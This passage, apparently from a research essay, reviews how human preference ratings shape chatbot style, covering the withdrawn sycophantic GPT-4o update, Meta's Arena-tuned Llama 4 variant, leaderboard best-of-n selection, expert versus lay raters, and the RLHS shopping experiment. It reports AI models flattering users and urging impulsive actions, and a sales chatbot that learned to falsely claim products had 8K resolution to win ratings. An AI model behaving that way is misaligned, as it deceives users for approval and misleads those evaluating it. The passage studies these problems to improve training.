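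This case has the best evidence of those here that a reward caused a habit, because OpenAI could inspect the reward and watch the habit grow during training. But the evidence doesn't include a comparison with a model trained without the reward, and OpenAI gave no counts for any model trained after the fix. OpenAI also doesn't say whether the reward came from people's choices or a model's judgements, so the case can't show that hurried human comparisons caused the habit.

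### An older list of words

Before the goblins, readers had learned to associate words such as "delve" and "intricate" with chatbots. *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research on this vocabulary. One study it covers, Juzek and Ward (2024), identified 21 such words by tracking trends in scientific abstracts and comparing human abstracts with ones written by GPT-3.5. Comparisons between models suggested that preference training may have contributed, but a small study of human preferences did not settle the mechanism. The cause is therefore much less certain than for the goblins, although the habit spread further. Another team looked for words used more often than expected in more than 15 million biomedical abstracts, and estimated that language models had processed at least 13.5% of those published in 2024.

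### The update that flattered everyone

User ratings played a documented part in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, changed the system prompt late on Sunday to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

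The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately, including better use of memory, fresher data, and an extra reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' clicks sometimes favour agreeable answers.

Changes that are harmless on their own can combine badly. Suppose the primary reward scores a flattering answer 0.5 lower than a frank one, and two new rewards each score it 0.8 higher. If developers add either new reward alone, at 20% of the total weight, the flattering answer still scores 0.24 lower overall. If they add both at 20% each, the primary reward has only 60% of the weight, and the flattering answer scores 0.02 higher. OpenAI has not published its actual weights, and some of its changes may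 not have been rewards.

The update almost certainly caused the flattery, which began when it was released and led OpenAI to restore the earlier model. The role of the thumbs-up data is less certain. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, wrote that each change "may have played a part", and did not publish a test of the same update without the new reward.

Other research makes the explanation more plausible. Wu and colleagues summarise experiments by Cheng and colleagues (2026), who found that eleven models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Participants who received validating advice about a conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, but they preferred the validating assistants and trusted them more. If ChatGPT's users are similar, a reward based on their clicks would also favour validating answers. Unlike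 a paid rater comparing explanations of somebody else's lease, these users were asking about their own lives, so having a stake in the answer evidently doesn't prevent the problem.

None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to deploy a model measured sycophancy. Some expert testers sensed a problem, but they worried more about tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable numbers from benchmarks and users over the testers' impressions, and later called this "the wrong call".

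Standard benchmarks may be particularly bad at detecting such changes. Wu and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models to sound warmer. The warmer models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher on tasks where mistakes matter, and they affirmed false beliefs more often, especially when the user sounded sad. Their scores on standard benchmarks held up. This is stronger evidence of cause than OpenAI's account because Ibrahim and colleagues compared each model with its own earlier version, though they trained directly for warmth rather than on users' clicks.

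In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later committed to adding sycophancy tests to its release process and to blocking launches over behaviour problems, even if user trials looked good and the only evidence of a problem was testers' impressions. It also planned an opt-in testing phase so that users could give feedback before a release.

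### Two models called Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model anyone could download, on 5 April 2025. Its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), advertised a second-place score of 1417 on Arena. The same sentence attributed that score to "an experimental chat version", which was not the version Meta had released.

LMArena, which ran the leaderboard by then, published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's comparisons. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the model's answers as consistently longer and more formatted, with frequent emoticons. With LMArena's style control applied, the model dropped from second place to fifth. The version that people could download ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it.

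The gap between fifth and 32nd suggests that length and formatting account for only part of the experimental version's success. Its cheerful tone might explain some of the rest, since Chen and colleagues found that adjusting for tone and emojis also lowered its rank. It may also have given better answers. Ranks are a rough guide here, because neighbouring models often had very close scores.

Nobody disputes that Meta tuned the model for chat. The blogger Simon Willison (2025) reposted LMArena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Meta replied that it experiments with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. Meta also denied a separate accusation that it had trained on test sets. Yann LeCun, then leaving as Meta's chief AI scientist,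 later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports the interview and adds that LeCun had had almost no involvement in Meta's language models since the first Llama.

There is strong evidence in this case that tuning for votes led to conspicuously styled answers, because Meta and the leaderboard's operator both described the tuning. But Meta did not explain which data or rewards distinguished the experimental version. Meta also had not released that version for download, so its rank misled the people who chose Maverick because of it.

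### Picking the winner from 27 variants

The experimental version was one of many. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected Arena comparisons between January and March 2025 and identified 27 unnamed models that Meta was testing there before the Llama 4 release, as well as ten from Google. A developer could see how each variant scored and publish only the best result, which amounts to best-of-n selection among models instead of answers.

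Part of the gain from testing several models and keeping the best score is luck. Singh and colleagues, most of whom worked at Cohere, a company with its own models on Arena, submitted the same small Cohere model twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Both scores had margins of error of around 20 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance, as LMArena pointed out in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. But a developer who can discard the lower score still benefits from that difference. If those margins are ordinary 95% intervals, the highest score among 27 identical copies would be about 21 points too high on average.

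Singh and colleagues and LMArena disagreed about how large the effect is in practice. Singh and colleagues' simulations gave a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from testing twenty in another. These figures must assume different spreads of scores, because testing more variants raises the expected maximum. The first requires a standard deviation of about 65 points, and the second about 27. LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of 11 points after fifty tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrived.

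New votes remove the luck, but not real differences in what voters like. Singh and colleagues also submitted two versions of a larger model, which had done about equally well on internal tests. The versions scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them, although their margins of error overlapped slightly. LMArena argued that any lasting gain has to come from a better model, and that a benchmark should help developers find their best models. That follows if the votes measure quality. But if they partly measure length and tone, a developer choosing among 27 variants will partly select for those traits, and new votes will confirm the choice.

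Singh and colleagues also tested what developers can gain by training on Arena's data. They fine-tuned a model on mixtures containing 0%, 30% or 70% Arena data, keeping the total amount of training the same. Its win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% with 70%, while its performance on other tasks improved little. This is one of the few controlled comparisons in the dispute, and it is consistent with the idea that training on Arena data makes a model better at winning that kind of comparison. LMArena replied, correctly, that Arena-Hard uses 500 fixed prompts and an LLM judge, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain with human voters. Some of the improvement may also have been useful, because the data came from questions that people actually asked.

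LMArena denied favouring large companies and said that its policy on private testing had been public since March 2024. In an updated policy, LMArena (2025) said that every developer may test several variants. If a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, LMArena also began marking the score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in. In September 2025, Arena introduced a similar label for any released model that had first appeared anonymously. Both labels warn readers that a score may partly reflect luck. Singh and colleagues had asked for more, including a limit of perhaps three private variants at a time and publication of every score, but the updated policy included neither.

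### How developers look for verbal habits now

Developers discussed their models' verbal habits more openly in 2026 but published few measurements. OpenAI announced in *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (March 2026) that it had cut back on phrases such as "Stop. Take a breath." It described tone as one of the problems that "don't always show up in benchmarks" and said the changes reflected user feedback.

OpenAI's own examples show that such habits can persist in a newer model. Asked why someone can't find love in San Francisco, the older model began by assuring the user that "you're not broken". OpenAI praised the new model for skipping this, but the new model's first sentence still says that the trouble usually isn't "because there's something wrong with them". Its answer also has nine numbered sections, compared with six in the older model's. In another pair, about a baseball signing, both models describe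 something as not just one thing but a sign of something larger. OpenAI picked these examples to demonstrate an improvement, so they probably don't understate it, but there are too few to show how often either model writes this way.

The goblin investigation gave OpenAI new tools for auditing its models' behaviour. According to Wu and colleagues, a September 2026 note on GPT-6 Sol and Luna also addressed stock terminology and awkward phrasing, again giving selected examples but no overall rate.

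Anthropic has published scores for sycophancy, which it defines as unprompted and excessive praise, agreement or contrition. Wu and colleagues report that, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 and Opus 5 averaged 1.77. Each average came from about 4,000 automated investigations, so the scores don't show what share of ordinary conversations contain flattery.

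Anthropic has relied on descriptions of its models' vocabulary. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview includes a chapter of staff impressions. An online summary of that chapter, *Section 7*, reports that Anthropic showed the model internal discussions about it and asked it to describe its own behaviour. The model listed habits including em dashes, the words "genuinely" and "wedge", and the phrase "belt and suspenders". A developer could use such a list to decide what to count, but it doesn't show how common the habits are or which part of training produced them.

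Wu and colleagues found few comparable measurements for the newest models from any of the eight developers they reviewed. Google's model cards cover tone only in refusals, and xAI's documentation has no general measure of verbal tics. Xiaomi counted repeated calls to software tools in its latest model and replaced the version it was serving, but it did not count repeated phrases.

One proposal is to record two rates for each pattern, the share of answers that contain it and the share that contain it without good reason. Suppose 3% of answers mention frogs, and nine-tenths of those respond to questions about frogs while the rest have no good reason to mention them. The first rate is 3% and the second is 0.3%. A program can calculate the first by searching for a word, but for the second, someone has to read each answer and judge whether the mention belongs there.

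## Is visible style part of what makes an answer useful?

Whether a playful detail such as a frog belongs in an answer depends on what the reader wanted, and some readers want to be amused. Lambert defends style partly on these grounds in an appendix to his textbook, replying to critics who used to dismiss preference training as "just style transfer", as if it only changed the surface of an answer. He argues that people have always valued style, and that retelling familiar material can produce a bestseller, as it did with *Sapiens*. He considers style "intertwined with what the information is" and crucial to how people learn it.

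Lambert's main example from a released model is Llama 3, which did extremely well on Arena. He attributes this to its personality, which was more fun, succinct and clever than that of other models at the time. Even if preference training only made models more fun to use, he would still consider it valuable. Llama 3's success also suggests that voters don't simply reward length. Another example, Starling Beta, however, wrote longer answers after its developers trained it with a reward model, and it rose ten places on Arena. Lambert thinks the extra length helped the people rating it, but the evidence is their votes, which the critics distrust.

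Lambert also compares two replies to someone who is panicking about a presentation. The blunt one says to practise, sleep and stop overthinking. The warm one says that the reaction is normal and suggests practising once and choosing one or two points for the audience to remember. Most people would probably prefer the warm reply, but it also contains better advice, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement comes from its tone.

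A pair of real answers shows the same difficulty. Lambert asked two versions of Tülu 3 what reinforcement learning from human feedback is. The version without preference training wrote four plain paragraphs. The version trained with DPO wrote a longer answer full of bold headings and numbered lists, which Lambert says contains similar information. It does add one point that is central to the method, that the system infers a reward function from comparisons between pairs. But that point is the fourth of five items that are numbered despite having no order, and a newcomer could easily mistake them for stages. Preference training seems to have improved the content of this answer while adding a format that could mislead.

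Lambert also rejects the "superficial alignment hypothesis", the idea that models learn nearly everything in their first stage of training and that later training mostly teaches them which format to use. He points out that reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can teach a model to reason at length and do better on other reasoning tests. This is a good reason not to call all later training cosmetic. However, those gains come from checking answers, so they are weak evidence about the value of what raters like. Lambert concedes that longer answers can feel more thorough to people who evaluate them quickly.

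### Whose taste counts?

One can go further than Lambert and argue that an answer is for the person who asked, and people know what they like to read, so researchers who call a preference superficial may just be substituting their own taste for the reader's. The complaints about eyeball kicks came from a fiction teacher and several bloggers, while newspaper readers chose Claude's passages about as often as those of famous authors. Correcting reward models for length has also made answers worse for people who wanted longer ones.

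Readers' own reports support this view. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), participants compared texts by people and by AI, and found the AI text easier to read about 70% of the time. They also tended to assume that a person had written the more readable text, so they weren't just favouring text they thought was AI-generated.

A reader is the best judge of whether a text was pleasant or easy to read, and for a bedtime story that may be most of what matters. A tenant can also say whether an explanation of their lease seemed clear, but is no better placed than anyone else to judge whether it gave the right deadline.

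### When the format has to be exact

Exact compliance also has a defence that doesn't depend on taste. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *We Need Structured Output*, surveyed 51 professionals at a large technology company and collected 134 situations where respondents needed to constrain a model's output. About 26% involved a standard format or template, 24% a choice from a fixed list, 16% valid JSON (a strict format for exchanging data between programs) and 16% a length limit.

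Many of these requirements came from whatever would receive the output. One respondent needed titles of no more than 100 characters because YouTube would reject longer ones. Another wanted news summaries to follow a style guide that recommended the active voice. Others used models to label reviews as positive, negative or neutral. A program that accepts only the word "Positive" can fail if the model adds an explanation. A human rater might like that explanation, so training on human preferences can make a model less likely to follow the required format exactly.

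Longer instructions leave more room for failure. *AGENTIF* (2025) collected instructions from 50 real agent applications, in which models use software tools to carry out tasks. According to *SEIF* (2026), these instructions average 1,723 words and 11.9 constraints, including limits on which tools the model may use and under what conditions.

Format can also affect whether a person can use an answer at all. In *Modifications to consent documentation with adults with communication disorders following brain injury*, participants said that shorter paragraphs, highlighting and bullet points made research information easier to understand. One participant had only skimmed an earlier version because it seemed too long, although it was one page.

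Following the required format is therefore necessary but not sufficient. If a lease requires sixty days' notice and a model writes thirty in valid JSON, the program that reads it will accept the value and may schedule the tenant's letter a month late without anyone checking. Suppose a model gets the content right 90% of the time and the format right 80% of the time, and the two kinds of error are independent. Then 72% of its outputs are usable. Perfect formatting would raise that to 90%, but if the training that achieved it also cut correct content to 70%, only 70% would be usable.

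### What do people ask for?

The case for exact compliance is strongest for constraints that people really need. In *WILDIFEVAL*, Lior, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) looked for such constraints in a million chatbot conversations. They took the first message of each, removed coding and non-English requests, and kept the 10% that a language model was most confident contained constraints. Further filtering left 7,523 tasks, with an average of 3.25 constraints each.

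The most common constraints were about content, such as what to include, avoid or emphasise. One user wanted a 16-line poem about a puppy who is nervous about being adopted. It had to mention his black spots and include at least two lines of dialogue from his new family. Another user asked the model to act as an encouraging yoga coach and correct three mistakes in a student's pose without mentioning any others. A short program can count the poem's lines, but it could not easily check whether the family is speaking.

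Common tests often use stranger constraints. *IndicIFEval* (2026) lists the types used in IFEval, which include the number of words in capitals, placeholders and highlighted sections in an answer. Pyatkin and colleagues say that users add constraints to get a more useful answer. That explanation fits the puppy's spots much better than it fits one of their own examples, which is to mention "abracadabra" at least three times.

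Real users also set word limits and ask for bullet points, so an artificial test of counting can measure a skill that people want. Length was the hardest kind of constraint for the 14 models that Lior and colleagues tested, especially when users wanted an exact number of words.

Lior and colleagues also found that their test and IFEval ranked models similarly, putting about 95% of pairs of models in the same order (a Kendall's tau of 0.9). But their test's correlation with MMLU, a knowledge test, was even higher, at 0.96. The models ranged from half a billion to 671 billion parameters, and larger models tend to do better on most tests. The agreement with IFEval is therefore weak evidence that training on IFEval's constraints would help a model write the puppy's poem.

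The collection also has gaps. Some of the more complex requests were attempts to trick the chatbots into breaking their rules, and the filter was more likely to keep requests that stated their constraints explicitly. Removing the coding requests also excluded many of the people most likely to need JSON.

### When does formatting carry information?

A numbered list helps the tenant if the numbers give the order of the steps: write the letter, deliver it at least sixty days before the lease ends, and keep proof of delivery. Numbering three unrelated facts about leases makes them look ordered when they aren't. Bold text can help the reader find the deadline in a long answer, but the reader of a two-line reply would see it anyway, so there the bold mainly makes the reply look careful.

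Formatting can be judged partly by what it tells the reader. Bolding one fact out of ten shows the reader which to check first, but bolding all ten doesn't. *DxHF* (2025) cites an experiment in which limiting the number of highlighted words improved reading performance. In the conversations studied in *User Prompting Strategies and ChatGPT Contextual Adaptation Shape Conversational Information-Seeking Experiences* (2025), ChatGPT's replies contained an average of 10.6 pieces of bold text. Whether that is too many depends on how long the replies were and what the bold text marked.

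Tone can pass the same test. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people answers from older models and asked how likely each was to be right. Long and short versions of the explanations began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". A third version gave only the answer and the statement of confidence.

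Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The chance that someone rated a randomly chosen right answer above a wrong one was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation, where guessing gives 0.5. When the researchers analysed only the cases where the stated confidence matched the model's internal confidence, people were better at telling them apart. The opening words were informative because they varied with the chance of an error, whereas the extra length only made the answers more convincing.

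Most participants knew little about the subjects and couldn't check the explanations, so an expert might have got more out of the longer ones.

### Does presentation help people understand?

Few experiments have changed the length or formatting of chatbot answers while keeping the content fixed, and then measured whether people understood more, did a task better or saved time. Research on medical information comes closer to holding content fixed, but its results are mixed. *Effect of different visual presentations on the comprehension of prognostic information*, a systematic review, found three comparisons of tables with ordinary text:

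| Topic | Correct answers with text | Correct answers with a table |
|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer | 64% | 61% |
| Breast cancer | 61% | 60% |
| Middle ear infection | 72% | 85% |

Only the difference for ear infections was larger than chance would easily explain. A table may suit that topic because readers had to compare outcomes with and without antibiotics, though three studies are too few to establish this.

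The evidence for simpler wording is stronger. In *From Complexity to Clarity* (2024), people read either complex summaries from the journal PNAS or simpler ones written by GPT. Those who read the simpler ones understood the science better and wrote more accurate summaries of it, though language models judged the accuracy. This is good evidence for Lambert's claim that style affects learning. But simplifying a text can also remove detail, so the two groups may not have read quite the same content.

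The evidence on length is weaker. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 people to judge GPT-5's answers to reasoning questions, some with a planted wrong conclusion. People caught an estimated 54% of the errors in medium-length answers, compared with 25% in short ones and 31% in long ones. But there were only seven wrong answers, two or three at each length, and they were to different questions. The errors in the medium-length answers may simply have been easier to spot.

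Observations of real conversations suggest that the best length depends on the situation. In *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026), each additional 100 words in a tutor's reply was associated with about 20% lower odds that the student showed understanding, while concrete elaboration was associated with better understanding even after adjusting for length. In *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026), longer answers about finance were associated with less misunderstanding when the text was hard to read. Neither study varied answer length experimentally, and students' confusion may have led to longer replies.

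Length also affects which parts people read. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) tracked readers' eyes and found that they gave the most attention to the beginning of an answer, especially when the answer was long. A reassuring opening therefore takes up the part readers are most likely to look at. Reassurance may belong there for the person panicking about a presentation, but the tenant needs to see the deadline first.

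### Where do the two sides disagree?

Both sides can accept that good presentation helps people. They disagree more about whether people's immediate preferences predict what will help them. Fonts are a clean test because changing the font leaves every word the same. Readability Matters' *Can we Accelerate Adult Reading?* reports that the right font could make people read much faster without reducing comprehension. Of the 386 adults, 80% believed their preferred font would be their best, but this was true for only 18%. Reading speed is hard to measure precisely on short passages, which makes an exact match less likely, but people were clearly overconfident about what helped them.

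Preference ratings can also fail to reflect differences in understanding. *Comparison of blogshots with plain language summaries of Cochrane systematic reviews* tested two ways of presenting medical evidence with 238 people. Blogshots, brief summaries designed for social media, got almost the same preference ratings as the longer plain language summaries. But people who read the blogshots answered slightly more questions correctly, 7.01 out of 8 compared with 6.46. In another experiment, described by Friedman and colleagues, people preferred more AI help with taking notes but did better on a test after a moderate amount.

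These studies make it risky to assume that the preferred answer is the more helpful one. But they are small and cover quite different tasks, and none shows that preferences are generally misleading. Feedback collected after people have used an answer could test the assumption more directly.

The same feature can also help in one context and hurt in another. *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing* (2025) reports interviews with legal experts about a tool that fades less important words to make skimming easier. One said it saved them the first reading. Others, including some who had praised the tool, worried about missing small words that change the meaning. In the lease, fading "unless" or "at least" could hide the condition the tenant most needs to notice.

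The link between formatting and votes also depends on context. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analysed votes on the French site compar:IA and found that bold text was associated with winning in most kinds of task, while the effects of lists, headers and emojis were less consistent. The advantage of bold text was smaller in conversations with several turns. A reward model that learned to favour bold text in every context would reward it where it isn't useful, even if every vote it was trained on was sensible.

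Someone then has to decide which preferences a model should follow. Lambert acknowledges that developers train models on the average preferences of many people, which don't represent every user. Suppose 60% of people prefer a detailed answer and 40% a brief one, and the starting model writes each equally often. With β at 0.1, training magnifies that preference until the model writes the detailed answer 98% of the time. The 40% who prefer brief answers would almost never get one, so respecting people's preferences is a poor defence of that result.

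Letting users choose the length and format would serve both groups better and answer much of the complaint that researchers impose their own taste. But a tenant who asks for the briefest answer may not know that it will leave out the notice deadline. Someone who defends users' choices could still want the model to include the deadline, or at least to warn the tenant that it is missing.

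## Would experts, more time or later feedback give better labels?

A rater comparing two explanations of the lease might not notice a missing deadline either, and could label the incomplete one as better. Developers might avoid this by asking someone who knows leases, giving the rater more time and help with checking, or collecting the label after the tenant has acted on the advice. Each change addresses a different reason why brief comparisons might favour answers that conspicuously match a style.

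### Expert and general readers

If showy writing wins because untrained readers don't recognise the tricks, experts should choose differently. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) tested this with literary prose. Three chatbots and writers from Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 celebrated authors, using the same instructions and sample excerpts. 28 MFA-trained readers and 516 college-educated general readers compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which.

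The MFA-trained readers chose the human passage for writing quality about 73% of the time, and the general readers chose it about 43% of the time. The paper reports these preferences as odds ratios of 0.13 and 1.82, which divide the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one. When there are only two passages to choose from, that ratio is the square of the ordinary odds of choosing the AI passage, so both preferences look stronger than they were.

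The experts also agreed with each other more than the general readers did, scoring 0.41 compared with 0.08 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. More votes from general readers would average out their individual differences, but the result would still reflect their mild preference for the AI passages rather than the experts' view.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, examined the reasons readers gave, apparently using the same expert judgements and a panel of 131 lay judges. The lay judges tended to praise passages that flowed well or were easier to follow. Experts wrote more about the narrator's perspective and how particular images worked, and they criticised overwriting. One lay judge complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was known for long sentences. The lay judges'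 reasons only partly fit the argument about conspicuous markers. Readers quickly notice whether prose is easy to read, but liking easy prose is different from liking showy metaphors.

The experts also have their own tastes. The same 28 people wrote the human passages, although nobody judged their own. All but one had taken or were taking an MFA, so they may agree partly because similar programmes taught them to value similar things. One later admitted looking mainly for "just readability", so expertise doesn't always stop people from choosing the easier text.

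The experts apparently did not object to machine writing as such. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors, the experts chose its passages 58% of the time and the general readers 70%. Before fine-tuning, experts tended to reject passages that detection software recognised as AI-written, and measurable habits of style, particularly clichés, accounted for about 16% of that effect. After fine-tuning, they accounted for almost none of it.

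Experts agree more on some qualities than on others. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), which evaluates chatbots' emotional support, agreement between experts was 0.80 on the Soothe factor but only 0.40 on the Endorse factor. Agreement between lay raters was 0.27 and 0.08, but this was measured with a different statistic, so the gap between experts and lay raters is approximate.

### Would expert labels change the models?

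The fine-tuned GPT-4o learned from authors' books rather than from the experts' choices. Its success shows that developers can remove some habits experts dislike without collecting any preferences, but it doesn't show what training on expert labels would do.

Public votes may be a poor substitute for expert labels. In *LitBench* (2026), Fein, Russo and colleagues trained reward models on 43,827 pairs of stories from a Reddit writing forum, treating the story with more upvotes as the better one. Their best models agreed with the votes on 78% of new pairs, compared with 73% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best judge without special training. They then tried their best reward model on five tests released with *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025). The data in these tests come largely from experts' edits and labels. The model scored 67% on one test and between 47% and 54% on the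 other four, where guessing would give 50%.

A difference in taste can't be the whole explanation. People wrote the Reddit stories, while language models wrote most of the texts in the other tests. One of the four tests with poor results is named after LM Arena, where the public votes. When 46 crowd workers compared the AI stories that the reward model had ranked best and worst for each prompt, they agreed with its ranking only 56.4% of the time. The reward model seems to have judged machine-written text poorly even by lay readers' standards.

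Expert labels are expensive but affordable. Chakrabarty and Dhillon paid $75 for ten judgements of writing quality. At that rate, one judgement on each of the 66,000 pairs used to train R1's helpfulness reward model would cost about $495,000, and three would cost nearly $1.5 million. The developer would also need experts in other subjects, such as lawyers to judge answers about leases and doctors to judge answers about rashes.

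Expert raters are better at telling quality from a marker of quality. But they also compare one pair at a time, so using them doesn't solve the problem of repetition. For fiction, it is also unclear whose taste to follow, since a publisher of popular novels might reasonably choose that of general readers.

### Do raters need more time?

Paid raters sometimes take their time. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), they spent an average of seven minutes (419 seconds) comparing two long answers to a difficult question. Marking the passages they liked and disliked brought the total to 455 seconds, only 9% more. A language model then rewrote the disliked passages, which produced about ten preference pairs from each comparison instead of one. These pairs show which part of an answer the rater disliked, so a reward model trained on them is less likely to learn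 to reward layout when the rater's choice was based on content.

People who spend longer reading the answers can still change their minds about which is better. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people repeat their comparisons after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. Slight preferences were so inconsistent that the researchers tested models only on pairs where someone had called one answer "much better". Most developers discard the distinction between slight and strong preferences before training.

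Even fifty minutes may not be enough for a hard task. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), contractors with a median of five years' experience in Python reviewed code written by ChatGPT. They typically spent about fifty minutes on each review, yet they caught far fewer planted bugs than language models did. Some didn't know the particular software involved, and more time might not have fixed that.

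### Help with checking

McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI used these reviews to test CriticGPT, a model that writes critiques of other models' answers. To train it, contractors hid bugs in code and ranked several critiques of the code, and OpenAI rewarded the model for critiques that would rank highly. On errors ChatGPT had made itself, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. CriticGPT also invented bugs. Contractors who edited its critiques passed on fewer invented bugs than it did alone and caught about as many real ones.

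The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called "flawless", and asked people to review those where it reported a problem. In 24% of cases, the reviewers agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second rater marked "flawless" answers down that much 6% of the time. Part of the gap may arise because the reviewers saw only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. OpenAI did not train a model on the improved labels, and the researchers warn that critics could introduce consistent biases.

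*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a later Google DeepMind project, examined which kind of help works when people judge whether sentences from Gemini's answers are accurate. The researchers built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict with a confidence level. People took over on the 280 of 1,918 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident.

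| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Individual people | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of several people | 80.6% |
| AI fact-checker | 87.7% |
| Fact-checker, with people deciding the uncertain cases | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing the fact-checker's evidence | 91.3% |

Seeing only the search results and quotations raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the fact-checker's verdict was right, and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Adding the reasoning and the verdict raised accuracy further, to about 85%, when the verdict was right. But when it was wrong, people followed it and made mistakes they would have avoided alone, and the overall benefit disappeared.

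Showing evidence no longer helped in a later round, when the same pool of raters had more practice. Raters working alone reached 82.7% on the full set of sentences, and seeing the full display with verdicts and confidence made them less accurate. Raters also worked more slowly, averaging about 13 sentences an hour across conditions, down from about 25 in the first round. Extra time may explain some of their improvement, but the researchers didn't vary it separately from practice.

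This kind of help makes correctness easier to check, which weakens the premise that markers are much easier to notice. A rater who sees the lease clause quoted beside each explanation can spot a wrong notice period almost as easily as a heading. It also requires a second AI system, whose errors can spread to the labels. These experiments measured accuracy on single sentences, and a rater can confirm every sentence in an explanation without noticing that the explanation never mentions the deadline.

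### Judging after the purchase

Some faults become obvious only when someone acts on the advice. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, proposed reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, which delays the judgement until after a simulated outcome. Their main experiment is a shop with a sales chatbot:

1. A simulated customer has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and a choice of three products. The chatbot receives the full specifications, but the customer has to ask for them.
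2. The customer talks to the chatbot, then buys one product or none.
3. A language model acting as a simulator reveals whether the purchase meets the requirement.
4. Another simulated judgement follows, in which the customer compares two such experiences and picks the better one.
5. Those choices become preference pairs for DPO, or for a reward model and PPO.

For comparison, the researchers trained other chatbots on choices made before step 3. They scored the customer's actual benefit as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that failed the requirement. For a suitable purchase, they divided the lowest price of any suitable product by the price paid, so paying $1,800 when the cheapest 8K television cost $900 would score 0.5.

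With immediate feedback, a small Llama 2 model reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the average benefit was −0.71, so customers would on average have done better to buy nothing. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. With hindsight feedback, satisfaction fell to 0.41 but the benefit rose to 0.18.

The sales chatbot is cleaner evidence than the reading test by Wen and colleagues, where the policy wasn't given enough of the story to answer correctly. The chatbot had the facts and learned to misreport them because the customer rated it before finding out the truth.

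Liang and colleagues then tested two Llama 3 chatbots with 200 people. Each person shopped with one chatbot in one of ten scenarios, choosing from set questions and receiving answers the chatbot had generated in advance.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating afterwards | 2.65 | 3.71 |
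| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally before they learned the outcome. A company that collected ratings at the end of each chat would have seen no reason to prefer the honest one.

### How good must the simulator be?

Hindsight works because the simulator isn't given the chatbot's sales talk. A false claim can raise the customer's expectations without changing the resolution of the simulated television. Suppose an honest chatbot admits that no product has 8K, and the customer buys nothing, which scores 0. A dishonest one sells an unsuitable television, which scores −1 when the simulator is right. If the simulator mistakes one unsuitable purchase in five for a suitable one and scores it 1, the lie still averages −0.6 (0.8 × −1 + 0.2 × 1). Lying would score higher than honesty only if the simulator were wrong more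 than half the time.

The experiments support this tolerance for error. When the chatbot's own small model replaced the 70-billion-parameter simulator, the average benefit fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. But the calculation assumes that the simulator's errors are random. If the simulator always rated one brand favourably, a chatbot could learn to steer customers towards that brand. Although the chatbot's words can't influence the simulator directly, they do affect which purchase the simulator judges.

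The simulation also has to run for long enough. Liang and colleagues prove that outcomes after N simulated steps can change the difference in value between two policies by at most:

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

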